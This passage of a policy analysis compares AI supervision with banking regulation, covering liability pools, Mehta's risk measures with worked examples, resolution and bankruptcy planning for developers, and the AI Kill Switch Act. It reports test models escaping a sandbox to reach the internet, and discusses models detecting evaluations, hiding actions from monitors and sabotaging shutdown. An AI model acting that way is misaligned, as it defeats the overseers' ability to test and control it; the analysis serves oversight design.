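The industry owes nothing beyond $16.3 billion, and Congress decides whether to provide further help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as the third layer of the scheme, but the Act does not say where that money would come from. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself. Critics call the cap a subsidy, while supporters say victims are more certain of being paid.

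The scheme has never faced a very large accident. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost about $71 million in claims and legal fees, well within the first layer. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused over $90 billion of damage to the public. The scheme would cap liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors at $47.8 billion, roughly half that amount.

AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. Five developers paying $158 million each would add only $790 million to the first layer. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to promise about $3 billion. A fairer scheme would set contributions by size, so a developer with 40% of the sector's research spending would promise $6 billion and one with 2% would promise $300 million.

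A disaster might also leave all the contributors short of money at once, and their promise to pay afterwards is worth much less if the disaster bankrupts them. After an accident at one reactor, most of the others would probably keep earning, but if a jailbreak worked on every developer's models, officials might restrict all the models at once, just as the developers' payments fell due. Trout and colleagues also worry that a catastrophe could end the investment boom that funds the industry.

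CSIS adds that reactors are in known places, whereas a model's faults can harm thousands of unrelated businesses. Officials might have to decide whether a bad loan or a wrong diagnosis was part of the same AI accident before releasing any money. CSIS still thinks Congress should prepare a federal backstop for losses greater than the industry can bear. Trout and colleagues propose that the government ask for something in return, such as better security or regular premiums.

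| Buffer | What it pays for | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Capital reserve | The developer's own losses, then compensation if anything is left | The size of the reserve |
| Specialist AI policy | The harms named in the policy | $25–50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover | Emerging AI risks | About $300 million |
| Trout's deep mandate | Specified catastrophes | At least $2 billion, depending on the law |
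| Nuclear pool | Harm to the public from an accident at one reactor | About $16.3 billion |

Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds. Investors lend money at high interest, and the insurer keeps the money if a specified disaster happens. The money is already in a trust when the disaster strikes, which avoids the problem of bankrupt contributors. However, the bonds are expensive and supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

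### Buffers made of testing and isolation

Mehta's plan for a category of Systemically Important AI Institution would require buffers that take effect before harm occurs. The plan applies to models that laboratories use internally and has two layers.

The first layer is a reporting system. Laboratories' test teams, outside testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, thefts and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists in cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have agreed in advance how to respond, for example by cutting a model off from a network. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, would receive the reports, and CAISI would evaluate them.

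The second layer sets the buffers, using three measures. Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system the industry has seen. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, relative to the most widely used model. A capable model in a sealed environment would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for R once a model passes a certain capability level.

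Cumulative red-team hours (CRTH) measure how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access) for each group of testers

The maximum score for independence is 1. Access scores 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can fine-tune it, 0.4 for those who can send it requests faster than usual, and 0.2 for those with only ordinary access. An hour of testing by a fully independent expert with ordinary access therefore counts as twelve minutes.

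The alignment robustness score (ARS) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently a model refuses dangerous requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint, both under attack and during long tasks. A model that behaves well in a short conversation but ignores its limits after six hours of work would get a low score.

A high ECAR, too few weighted hours or a low ARS would each lead to stricter controls. Systemically important laboratories would face larger requirements, but Mehta gives no score or cut-off for designating them.

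### One model, three measures

Mehta works through an example, Model X, an imaginary research agent at a systemically important laboratory. The developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train it. It has many tools and a lasting memory and can do long tasks, but it cannot release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. About 400 researchers use it. It can also write to a system that feeds the company's products, which raises its reach to 0.15.

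3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The laboratory has not fully disclosed which tools the model can use, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85, and its reach could be as high as 0.25. The plan uses the cautious end of each range:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so the uncertainty alone puts Model X in that tier. A laboratory that wanted a lower score would have a reason to disclose more.

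Three groups have tested the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

The minimum for the strictest tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the minimum of 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse during long tasks.

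The model can then send data only to approved destinations. It loses its connection to the company's product systems until an independent audit is complete. The laboratory cannot give it more users or tools, and independent experts must test it further before anyone reconsiders its tier.

How long that testing takes depends heavily on access. Fully independent testers who could only send requests at a higher rate would need:

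412 ÷ 0.4 = 1,030 hours

With full access to the model's internals, the testers would need only 412 hours. Five people working 40 hours a week would finish in about two weeks instead of five. A laboratory in a hurry would therefore have an incentive to open its model to inspection, since it could save three weeks. But more testing would not raise the robustness score unless the laboratory also fixed the problems the testers found.

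The formula also has a loophole, because the laboratory's own team could make up the missing hours by working another 1,373 hours, without any new outside testing. The fourth control blocks this in the example, but a separate minimum for independent hours would be simpler.

These weights, ranges and minimums are illustrative, and nobody has tested the scheme. Mehta proposes starting with exercises that simulate a theft or a sabotaged training run and measure how quickly people respond. Until someone runs such exercises, there is no evidence that 1,000 weighted hours is safer than 500, or that a model scoring 0.75 causes fewer accidents than one scoring 0.62.

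OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face suggests a problem with the reach factor. The models were in a supposedly sealed environment, according to CSIS, but they found an unknown flaw in the software containing them and reached the internet. Suppose officials had scored such a model before the test, with 5 × 10^27 operations, an autonomy of 1 and a reach of only 0.005:

5 × 10^27 × 1 × 0.005 = 2.5 × 10^25

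That is half the threshold for the strictest tier. A minimum reach of 0.01 would have put the model exactly on the threshold, so the choice of minimum could matter more than anything else in the formula. For very capable models, it would be safer to assume the isolation might fail.

### Tightening the rules during a surge

Banking regulators can require extra capital when lending grows unusually fast, and release it in a downturn so that banks can keep lending. Mehta would similarly tighten AI controls when capabilities advance quickly and relax them when progress slows.

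The main signal would be a Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast the combined ECAR of the systemically important laboratories is rising. It would also include results on standard tests for agents and count models that cross preset danger thresholds. Officials would have to respond to the index publicly, but they would make the final decision. For example, if combined ECAR rose by 50% in a quarter, they might raise the testing minimum from 1,000 to 1,500 weighted hours.

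The index would cover anywhere from the past few weeks to the past few quarters, so that a laboratory could not escape by timing one release carefully. If a test showed a model had crossed a danger line, the controls could tighten immediately.

The index has the same flaw as the Basel scores, because autonomy and reach are measured relative to the leading system. If every laboratory's agents became twice as autonomous, their autonomy factors would stay the same, so ECAR would not reflect the change. If a rival released an agent twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the cautious value for Model X's autonomy would drop from 0.85 to 0.425. Its ECAR would then drop to about 3.2 × 10^25, and Model X would leave the strictest tier without becoming any safer. Officials could avoid this by measuring autonomy on a fixed scale, such as the length of task an agent can finish alone.

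Relaxing the controls is also harder to justify than in banking. A bank's buffer is there to be used in bad times, but a dangerous model remains dangerous when progress slows. Mehta argues for relaxing them partly because rules that visibly loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. It would be safer to relax the controls only after testing had shown that they were unnecessary.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

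Mehta identifies several limits to the analogy with banks, including that AI has no balance sheet to audit. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor who finds a missing loan knows that another figure is wrong too. No such equation links a model's autonomy to its robustness. An evaluator can confirm that testers worked 1,680 hours without knowing how many dangerous behaviours they missed.

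A developer's risk also has no market price. When a bank looks likely to fail, its lenders demand higher interest, which warns supervisors and puts pressure on the bank. A developer's share price mostly reflects expected profits, and can rise when the developer takes risks that could harm other people. Catastrophe bonds might provide a price for that risk, but Trout and colleagues doubt that investors know enough about frontier models to set a good one.

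If a bank's buffer runs out, a central bank can lend it money within hours. No institution can do anything comparable once a harmful model has copied itself to computers around the world. This is a good reason to require stronger precautions from AI developers than bank regulation would suggest.

Supervisors of AI developers also have less time than bank supervisors, because credit booms take years to build, while AI capabilities can change within weeks or a few months. A supervisor who spent six months calibrating the minimum for robustness might finish after laboratories had replaced the models on which the minimum was based.

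Another difference is that capital absorbs losses, while testing only reduces the chance of harm. If a bank with £10 million of capital loses £3 million, it has £7 million left and can see that it needs more. A developer with 1,000 weighted hours of testing still has 1,000 after an accident. Isolation is closer to a true buffer, since it can contain a model that has already started to misbehave.

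### How banks lowered their risk weights

When a formula determines a company's buffer, the company may choose inputs that reduce the requirement, as some banks have. Regulators let these banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. A bank could then reduce its risk-weighted assets, and so raise its capital ratio, by making favourable assumptions, such as by relying on data from years when few borrowers defaulted.

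During the 2007–08 crisis, the Basel Committee found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated these figures, according to The Eurofi Magazine (2024). Investors stopped trusting the ratios, which made the crisis worse.

The committee responded with an output floor. As Forvis Mazars' *Output Floor* explains, a bank that uses its own models must take the higher of two totals:

Risk-weighted assets = the higher of (the bank's modelled total) and (72.5% × the total under standard weights)

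A bank with £5 million of capital and £100 million of loans at a standard weight of 100% has a capital ratio of 5%. If the bank's own model halves the weight, its risk-weighted assets fall to £50 million and its ratio rises to 10%. The floor raises the risk-weighted assets to £72.5 million, which lowers the ratio to 6.9%. The floor therefore reduces the bank's gain from using its own model but does not eliminate it.

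Basel Committee figures in *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* show that the floor would determine the requirements of almost a quarter of banks by 2028, compared with 6% at the end of 2021. According to Eurofi (2025), Britain planned to introduce its version only in January 2027, nearly two decades after the crisis. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* reports that American proposals would not apply the floor to market risks that banks may still model themselves.

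The floor can also give banks a new incentive to take risks. When the floor sets a bank's capital requirement, the bank can swap safe loans for riskier ones with the same standard risk weight without needing more capital, at least until its own model produces a higher requirement than the floor.

### Whether AI developers could do the same

Mehta expects laboratories to game the AI measures too, and proposes three defences. Officials would publish standard tables for autonomy and reach, so that all trained evaluators would give a system the same score. Laboratories would publish both their own ECAR and the standard one, which would expose any large differences between the two. Outside auditors could check the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting.

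The standard tables would stop the simplest trick. Suppose Model X's laboratory claimed an autonomy of 0.50 and a reach of 0.10, for an ECAR of 1.5 × 10^25, while the standard tables gave the cautious values of 0.85 and 0.25. Officials should then use the standard score in full. If they copied the banks' 72.5%, they would get:

0.725 × 6.4 × 10^25 ≈ 4.6 × 10^25

That is below the threshold of 5 × 10^25, so Model X would fall outside the strictest tier. A discount that makes bank supervision somewhat less precise could, in AI supervision, exempt a model from the whole set of controls.

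Standard tables would be less effective against a laboratory that divided its work. If it ran Model X as two deployments with half the reach each, both would score about 3.2 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold, although together they could do as much damage as before. Officials would have to count all deployments of the same model together. The tables would also need frequent revision, because a new kind of agent might not fit any existing entry.

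The robustness score is the easiest to game. A laboratory could train its model to pass the standard tests without making it more reliable elsewhere. A model might also detect that it was being tested and behave better than usual. Banking rules offer no remedy for this, because borrowers do not become more creditworthy when a bank examiner looks at their loans. Supervisors would need secret tests that they changed often, and records of how the model behaved in ordinary use.

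Red-team hours are harder to fake, but testers could waste hundreds of them repeating attacks that others had already tried. Mehta would discount duplicated work, which would require someone to judge which attacks were really new. The defences would make crude manipulation harder, but they wouldn't ensure that a better score meant a safer model.

Officials who collect detailed reports on every laboratory's most capable models could also misuse them for surveillance or to punish companies out of political favour. Mehta would limit by law how officials may use the information, let laboratories challenge decisions in court, and have the powers expire unless the legislature renewed them.

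### The charge of false rigour

Mehta anticipates a harsher criticism, that the measures are estimates built on other estimates, that AI may move too fast for careful judgment, and that the agency that would run the scheme is reluctant to enforce rules. Ratios and tiers could therefore make supervision look rigorous without making anyone safer. This could be worse than having no scheme if a laboratory used a good score to justify giving a dangerous agent more freedom.

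The reply is that the plan copies the function of the banking rules but not their exact form. In Mehta's view, a pilot would calibrate the three measures and might prove them wrong. Bank risk weights are imperfect too, but they require banks to write down estimates that are tied to real requirements and that outsiders can challenge.

This argument supports a pilot, but it is a weak case for a law that already contains the formulas. In a pilot, officials could compare the scores with later incidents and drop a measure if high-scoring models caused as many incidents as low-scoring ones. A legislature that had written 1,000 hours and 0.75 into a statute might take years to correct those figures.

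Some of the controls do not need a score. A supervisor could already require the largest developers to restrict what internal agents can access, to test major updates on a few customers first, and to let independent experts examine a new model before hundreds of employees use it. The formulas could come later, once there is enough evidence to decide which models should get more freedom.

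## Planning for the failure of a large developer

Buffers can run out, so regulators also make the largest banks plan for their own failure. When an ordinary company fails, a bankruptcy court may take months to divide what is left among its creditors, but a bank's customers need their money the next morning. A public resolution authority therefore takes control of the bank, often over a weekend, and follows an existing resolution plan.

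### How a bank's plan works

Planning starts with a list of critical functions, the services whose sudden loss would harm people well beyond the bank. The list includes taking deposits and making payments. Trading currencies for the bank's own profit is probably not critical, so the authority can let that business close.

The bank then maps the companies, staff and contracts behind each function. A large banking group can contain hundreds of companies. Its payments business might belong to one of them, borrow staff from another and rent software through a third. If the software contract lets the supplier cancel when any part of the group fails, payments could stop even though the payments business is healthy. The bank can renegotiate that term in normal times, but would struggle to do so during a run.

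Next comes the choice of strategy. The authority can sell the bank whole, move the critical functions to a new owner and close the rest, or keep the bank open and make its investors pay for the losses. The last option is a bail-in, and it works only if the bank has issued enough debt that can absorb losses. Suppose a bank has £100 million of assets, funded by £85 million of deposits, £10 million of bail-in bonds and £5 million of capital. It then loses £8 million:

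Before the bail-in: £92m of assets − £95m owed = −£3m
After the bail-in: £92m of assets − £85m owed = £7m

The authority cancels the existing shares and turns the bonds into new ones. The bondholders, who lent £10 million, now own a bank with £7 million of capital, and the depositors lose nothing. International standards require G-SIBs to have capital and bail-in debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets.

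Staff then rehearse the plan, for example by valuing the bank's assets under a time limit. The authority judges whether the plan would work and can demand changes. Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, evaluates two further plans from UBS every year (FINMA, 2025). The recovery plan covers how the bank would save itself without state help, and the emergency plan covers how it would keep its most important functions going if both recovery and resolution failed.

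### What happened at Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had years of scandals, poor profits and changes of management. The failures of several American banks in early 2023 then sped up the loss of confidence in it. On 19 March it became the first global systemically important bank (G-SIB) to face imminent resolution, according to the Swiss Expert Group on Banking Stability.

Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that Credit Suisse earned full marks for resolution planning only months before its rescue. According to FINMA (2023), the Swiss regulator asked the bank in summer 2022 to prepare to sell parts of its business, and later the whole bank. By March 2023, FINMA had its own restructuring ready to use.

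The authorities instead had UBS, the other Swiss G-SIB, take over Credit Suisse, because they judged a merger faster and less risky. They arranged the deal in a single weekend. The government invoked emergency powers and promised billions in public money to cover UBS's potential losses, Swissinfo reports. It also guaranteed emergency loans from the central bank.

The merger also changed who bore the losses. The resolution plan would have imposed losses on a wider group of creditors and so needed less public support, according to The Asian Banker's *Some lessons for crisis management from recent bank failures*. Instead, the authorities cancelled only one class of bonds, AT1, which are designed to absorb losses in a crisis. Shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received UBS shares. Investors in similar bonds at other banks were briefly alarmed.

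Opinions differ on how badly this reflects on resolution plans. FSB (2023) concluded that the framework had given the Swiss an "executable alternative" to the merger. FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, said it gave the authorities options that had not existed ten years earlier. Both organisations were judging a system they had helped to build, and nobody knows whether a bail-in would have calmed the bank's customers. The FSB's further work also covers bail-in across borders, the speed of bank runs, and whether public funds for such emergencies are adequate, and a weekend rescue of a global bank depends on all three.

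The plan gave the authorities a choice, but they did not trust it enough to use it first. FINMA now wants more options. According to its *Recovery and resolution*, plans must prepare for an orderly market exit as well as for a restructuring that keeps the bank going. FINMA also found, once again, that the emergency plan of PostFinance, a smaller Swiss bank, was not ready to use.

An AI supervisor would also be tempted to arrange a merger. A rival could take over a failed developer's customers, models and staff in one deal, and would know how to run the business. But in the earlier example of five invented developers, Birch would have 70% of the sector's research compute if it bought Alder, and the next failure would be much worse. A supervisor needs at least one workable alternative to selling a failed developer to its nearest competitor.

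### When a developer runs out of money

No resolution authority exists for AI developers, so a failing American developer would go through ordinary bankruptcy. Under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, it could keep operating while a court supervised a restructuring or a sale. The process exists largely to repay creditors as much as possible.

There is very little precedent for the failure of a large AI developer. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, covers companies that adapt someone else's model or rent access to one. It deliberately excludes companies that both develop and provide a model, which include every frontier developer. Its main example, Builder.ai, went bankrupt in 2025 amid allegations that human programmers had done work it attributed to AI. Still, the existing rules give some idea of what would happen to a frontier developer's weights, data, computing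 contracts and staff.

A bankrupt company can sell its assets free of most earlier claims. Model weights are harder to sell, however, because the developer may have trained them on licensed data. In *The New Distressed Asset*, the law firm Spencer Fane warns that some licences let the data's owner withdraw when the developer becomes insolvent. No court has decided whether the model then becomes unusable. Copyright is also a risk because the court's approval of the sale may protect a buyer from claims over what the failed company did, but not from claims over the buyer's own use of the model.

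Where a developer files for bankruptcy could also matter. Chafetz and colleagues explain that, under the test used by the federal appeals court covering California, a company may be unable to keep a licence in bankruptcy if the law forbids transferring it without the owner's consent, even if the company does not intend to transfer it. The appeals court covering Massachusetts would let the company keep the licence as long as the owner still got what it had bargained for. A Californian developer could therefore lose rights to data it licenses by trying to reorganise.

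These doubts lower the price of the weights and may deter established companies that have the most to lose from a lawsuit. The remaining bidders could be the least careful. The US government can block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but ordinary bankruptcy law does not require a domestic buyer to show that it can protect a dangerous model from thieves. Weights are also easy to copy, so a developer could sell the same weights to five buyers. That could raise more money for creditors, but it would also give thieves five targets.

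Legislators could decide in advance who may buy a bankrupt developer's model weights. Buyers would have to meet the same security and testing requirements as the failed developer, and the supervisor would have to approve any second copy. If no bidder qualified, a custodian could seal one encrypted copy for investigators and ensure that every other copy was deleted. Creditors would recover less under this rule, so it should be in place before they lend so that they can charge for the risk.

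User data has slightly more protection. If a sale of personal information would break the company's privacy policy, the court may appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to report on it. The judge must consider the report, but the ombudsman cannot veto the sale. Lawmakers wrote this rule with simpler cases in mind, such as a shop selling its list of email addresses. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and other developers would pay well for those conversations as training data. Spencer Fane expects European privacy law to keep applying after a sale, which would help some users. A plan could help more users by giving everyone time to download and delete their records before a sale.

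Spencer Fane considers contracts for computing and storage nearly as valuable as the data. A company in Chapter 11 can keep its good contracts and reject the bad ones. It might transfer its best data centre contract to a rival that wants to train a new model, while hospitals still need that data centre to run the old one. Borrowing could also be difficult, because lenders want to know exactly what a company owns before they accept its assets as security. The servers could shut down before the court had made any arrangements.

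A failed developer's safety staff can resign on the day of the bankruptcy filing, and competitors would probably hire them within weeks. Whoever bought the developer's model would then own a powerful system without the people who knew its faults. A plan can reduce this danger by setting aside money to keep these staff and by having them record known weaknesses in advance.

Bail-in debt would help a developer much less than it helps a bank. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a month and spends $3 billion, including $100 million of interest. Turning all its bonds into shares would save the interest, but the developer would still lose $900 million a month. A bank in that position could at least hope for a central bank loan, but a developer needs cash in a trust that its other creditors cannot claim.

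### Keeping the service running

The outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026 are the clearest recent evidence of how many people depend on these services, but they were temporary. A bankruptcy could end a service permanently, so customers would need another service to switch to.

Rivals might not have room for them. If a failed developer had handled 40% of all AI requests, the others would have to increase their capacity by two-thirds:

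40% ÷ 60% ≈ 67%

Whoever took over a failed developer's customers would be unlikely to have enough spare chips to serve them. But the failed developer's chips would be idle, so a good plan would transfer its computing contracts along with its customers. This is another reason not to let a court sell those contracts to the highest bidder.

A hospital that relies on a model needs time to test a replacement. The supervisor could require developers to give critical organisations 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model, but a bankrupt developer can keep the model running that long only if someone has paid for it in advance. The cost depends on which customers get the full 90 days, so the plan should reserve the full period for those who cannot switch quickly.

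Suppliers of ordinary software have long used escrow for the same problem. They leave their source code with a third party, who gives it to customers if the supplier fails. A customer such as a hospital couldn't use a frontier model's weights, because it has no data centre to run them. Instead, the escrow agent could be a cloud company that already runs the model, with a licence that takes effect if the developer fails. Every extra copy of the weights is a security risk, so the supervisor should allow as few as possible.

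For undemanding work, an open-weight model may be a better backup, since it would still be usable if its developer failed. At least once a year, customers should run real work on whichever substitute they choose. A hospital that has named a competitor's model as its backup but never tested it may discover in an emergency that its prompts, medical software and staff training all depend on the old model.

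### Stopping a dangerous model

Mehta proposes an equivalent of the living will for safety failures, a plan agreed in advance for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Writing the plan would reveal hidden dependencies, because the developer would have to find out what would stop working if the model were switched off.

Laboratories have moved away from promising to pause. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause under certain conditions, but Mehta notes that a 2026 rewrite replaced such commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic still received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), partly for its comparatively established safety framework. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. A supervisor therefore cannot rely on even the better companies to have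 written a shutdown plan voluntarily.

The main American bill on this subject is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. The text of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company has duties if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

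- stop the model from running
- cut off all users
- suspend particular accounts or kinds of use
- shut the system down completely

Companies would report a "covered incident" within 15 days. Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or escaping control. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage.

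Once the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that an incident has occurred, the Secretary can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the weights and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied, which officials then verify. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

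A developer that defies an order could face fines of $20 million a day. After 25 days, the fines would equal a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold and 1% of a year's revenue for one that earns $50 billion a year.

The Hugging Face break-in made the bill prominent, but the bill would probably not have applied to it. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and cited the break-in as a reason to pass it, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Their draft, however, is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.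 A lawyer could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But "other structured testing" has no such condition, so Congress should state plainly that an escape from a test counts.

A second gap is that the Secretary must wait for an incident. If researchers showed that a released model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the Secretary could do nothing under the Kill Switch Act until an incident occurred. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would require only an imminent risk. The Kill Switch Act also sets no expiry date for an order and no test that a model must pass before it can return.

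In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. Otherwise it will lapse with the current Congress.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that divide AI incidents into four levels of severity. The guidelines take providers through the four phases that Chinese officials use for natural disasters: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. They are not binding, and China's existing AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to commit in advance to specific precautions at each level of dangerous capability. This proposal covers prevention and early warning,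 but does not settle who would switch off a model that hospitals are using.

### When the plans conflict

Planning for a financial or service failure means funding a model so that it keeps running, but a safety failure may require stopping the same model within the hour. The Kill Switch Act takes account of this conflict by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler measures such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not specify whether keeping the model running or stopping it takes priority.

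A plan could rank them in this order:

1. Stop the model from causing severe harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Protect people whose lives depend on the service, by any means that does not bring back the first danger.
3. Keep other customers running.
4. Repay creditors.

The first two aims can still collide, because withdrawing a model from hospitals might itself cost lives. Suppose officials think a newly found jailbreak has a 1% chance each day of leading to an attack that kills 10,000 people, while withdrawing the model from hospitals would cause five deaths a day:

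Leave everything running: 1% × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a day
Withdraw it from everyone: 5 expected deaths a day

Shutting down is clearly better. But if officials cut off everyone except 300 hospitals with known staff, the chance of an attack might fall to 0.01% a day. That is one expected death a day, which is better than either alternative. If the developer could only switch off the whole service at once, officials would have to choose between the two worse options. In a real emergency these probabilities would be guesses, but the example shows why a developer should be able to switch off one group of users at a time.

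The right fallback depends on what went wrong with the model. Restricting access works against a jailbreak, because the danger comes from the people using the jailbreak. If an update is faulty, returning to the previous version should be safe. If a model has been hiding its actions from monitors, the previous version may have the same tendency, since the developer probably trained it in much the same way. Hospitals that rely on the model would then need another company's model, or people to do the work by hand.

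A bankruptcy filing does not usually stop a regulator from enforcing safety law, so a shutdown order should still bind a bankrupt developer. Selling the model weights is a harder question, because creditors will want a quick sale, while investigators will want to keep the weights as evidence and the public may be safest if nobody has them. Under the ranking above, creditors have to wait to sell the weights.

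### A plan for an invented developer

Hazel is an invented developer with 500 million users. Most of them could manage without it for weeks, so it has far fewer critical functions than customers.

| Critical function | Who depends on it | Longest safe interruption | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting emergency calls | 20 ambulance services | 5 minutes | Human call handlers |
| Clinical software | 300 hospitals | 1 hour | Previous version, on a second company's cloud |
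| Fraud checks | 40 banks | 4 hours | A competitor's model |
| Guarding the weights and watching internal agents | Everyone | None | A custodian's security team |

Nobody buys the last function, so a bankruptcy court might treat it as a cost to cut. The supervisor should make sure that everything else loses its funding first.

Running Hazel's models costs $30 million a day, of which the critical customers account for 5%, or $1.5 million. The plan keeps the full service going for two weeks, then only the critical part until day 90. It also pays 150 security and safety staff, at $1 million a year each, to stay for the whole period:

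Full service: 14 days × $30m = $420m
Critical service: 76 days × $1.5m = $114m
Staff: 150 × $1m × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ $37m
Total ≈ $571m

Running everything for 90 days would cost $2.7 billion, not counting staff pay. Hazel puts the $571 million in a trust while it is still financially healthy.

If money runs short, the order of steps is:

1. When Hazel has nine months of cash left, the supervisor tells it to look for new investors or a buyer, and checks which bidders could protect the weights.
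2. At three months, the supervisor starts the plan. Hazel stops training new models and files for bankruptcy.
3. For two weeks everyone keeps access. Users download their data, and the critical customers start moving to their fallbacks.
4. From day 15 the consumer chatbot closes, unless a buyer has agreed to pay for it.
5. The judge chooses the best offer from the bidders that the supervisor has approved. If there is none by day 90, the weights go to the custodian.

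In a service failure, Hazel's engineers can restore the previous version without asking anyone. They tell the supervisor within an hour, and if the fault is still there after four hours, the supervisor can order a move to the fallbacks.

If there is a safety failure, Hazel's head of safety can suspend the model immediately, and the chief executive cannot overrule that decision. Internal agents and anonymous users lose access first. The ambulance services switch to human call handlers, and the banks switch to a competitor's model. Hospitals move to the previous version only if the safety regulator agrees that the previous version does not have the same fault. The regulator confirms or changes the suspension within 24 hours, after hearing from health officials, and its decision is final. The model returns when outside testers have shown in writing that the fault is gone.

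If both crises happen in the same week, the safety steps take priority. The supervisor freezes the sale, the trust pays for the hospitals' fallback, and the chatbot stays off even though Hazel badly needs the revenue.

The Swiss authorities did not use Credit Suisse's plan even though it had received full marks on paper, so the supervisor should watch Hazel carry out parts of its own plan. Once a year, ten hospitals could run on the fallback for a day, with the usual model ready if anything went wrong. Hazel could also cut off its internal agents without warning its researchers, and time how long they all take to stop.

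## Keeping stricter supervision from becoming a promise of rescue

A government that lists a developer as systemically important publicly admits that the developer's collapse would hurt many people. Lenders may conclude that the government would never let it collapse. They would then lend to it at lower interest rates than to its rivals, which would help the largest developers grow even though the list was meant to restrain them.

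### How hope of a rescue makes borrowing cheaper

Lenders charge a risky borrower more than a safe one, to make up for the loans that go bad. The extra interest is roughly:

Premium = chance of failure × share of the loan lost × (1 − chance of rescue)

A hypothetical developer has $100 billion of debt and a 4% chance of failing in any year. If it fails and nobody rescues it, its lenders lose half their money.

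| Chance of rescue, in lenders' eyes | Premium | Extra interest a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | $2.0 billion |
| 40% | 1.2% | $1.2 billion |
| 75% | 0.5% | $0.5 billion |

If lenders think a rescue is 75% likely, the developer saves $1.5 billion a year. A smaller rival with equally risky finances pays the full 2% because nobody expects the government to rescue it. The larger developer can spend the difference on chips or on undercutting the rival's prices.

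Lenders also penalise recklessness less. If the developer doubles its chance of failure to 8%, perhaps by ordering data centres it may be unable to pay for, its premium should rise by two percentage points. If lenders think a rescue is 75% likely, it rises by only half a point. Lenders can expect a rescue without any official promising one, and they expect it more as the developer grows, because its failure would do more damage.

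### What became of the banks' advantage

Economists can estimate how strongly creditors expect a rescue by comparing what a bank pays to borrow with how close it is to insolvency. If two banks are equally likely to get into trouble and one pays much less, its creditors probably expect to lose less if it does. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, estimated this for American G-SIBs before and after the 2007–08 crisis. According to the Australian National University, where two of them work, the data cover six large banks from 2001 to 2022.

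For the same risk of insolvency, the premium these banks paid on wholesale borrowing (from professional investors rather than ordinary depositors) rose by roughly 170% after the crisis. A bank that used to pay a premium of 0.5% would now pay 1.35%. The likelihood that the government would not bail out an insolvent G-SIB more than doubled. The two results are consistent, because by the formula above, the premium would rise by 170% if the chance of no rescue rose from, say, 30% to 81%.

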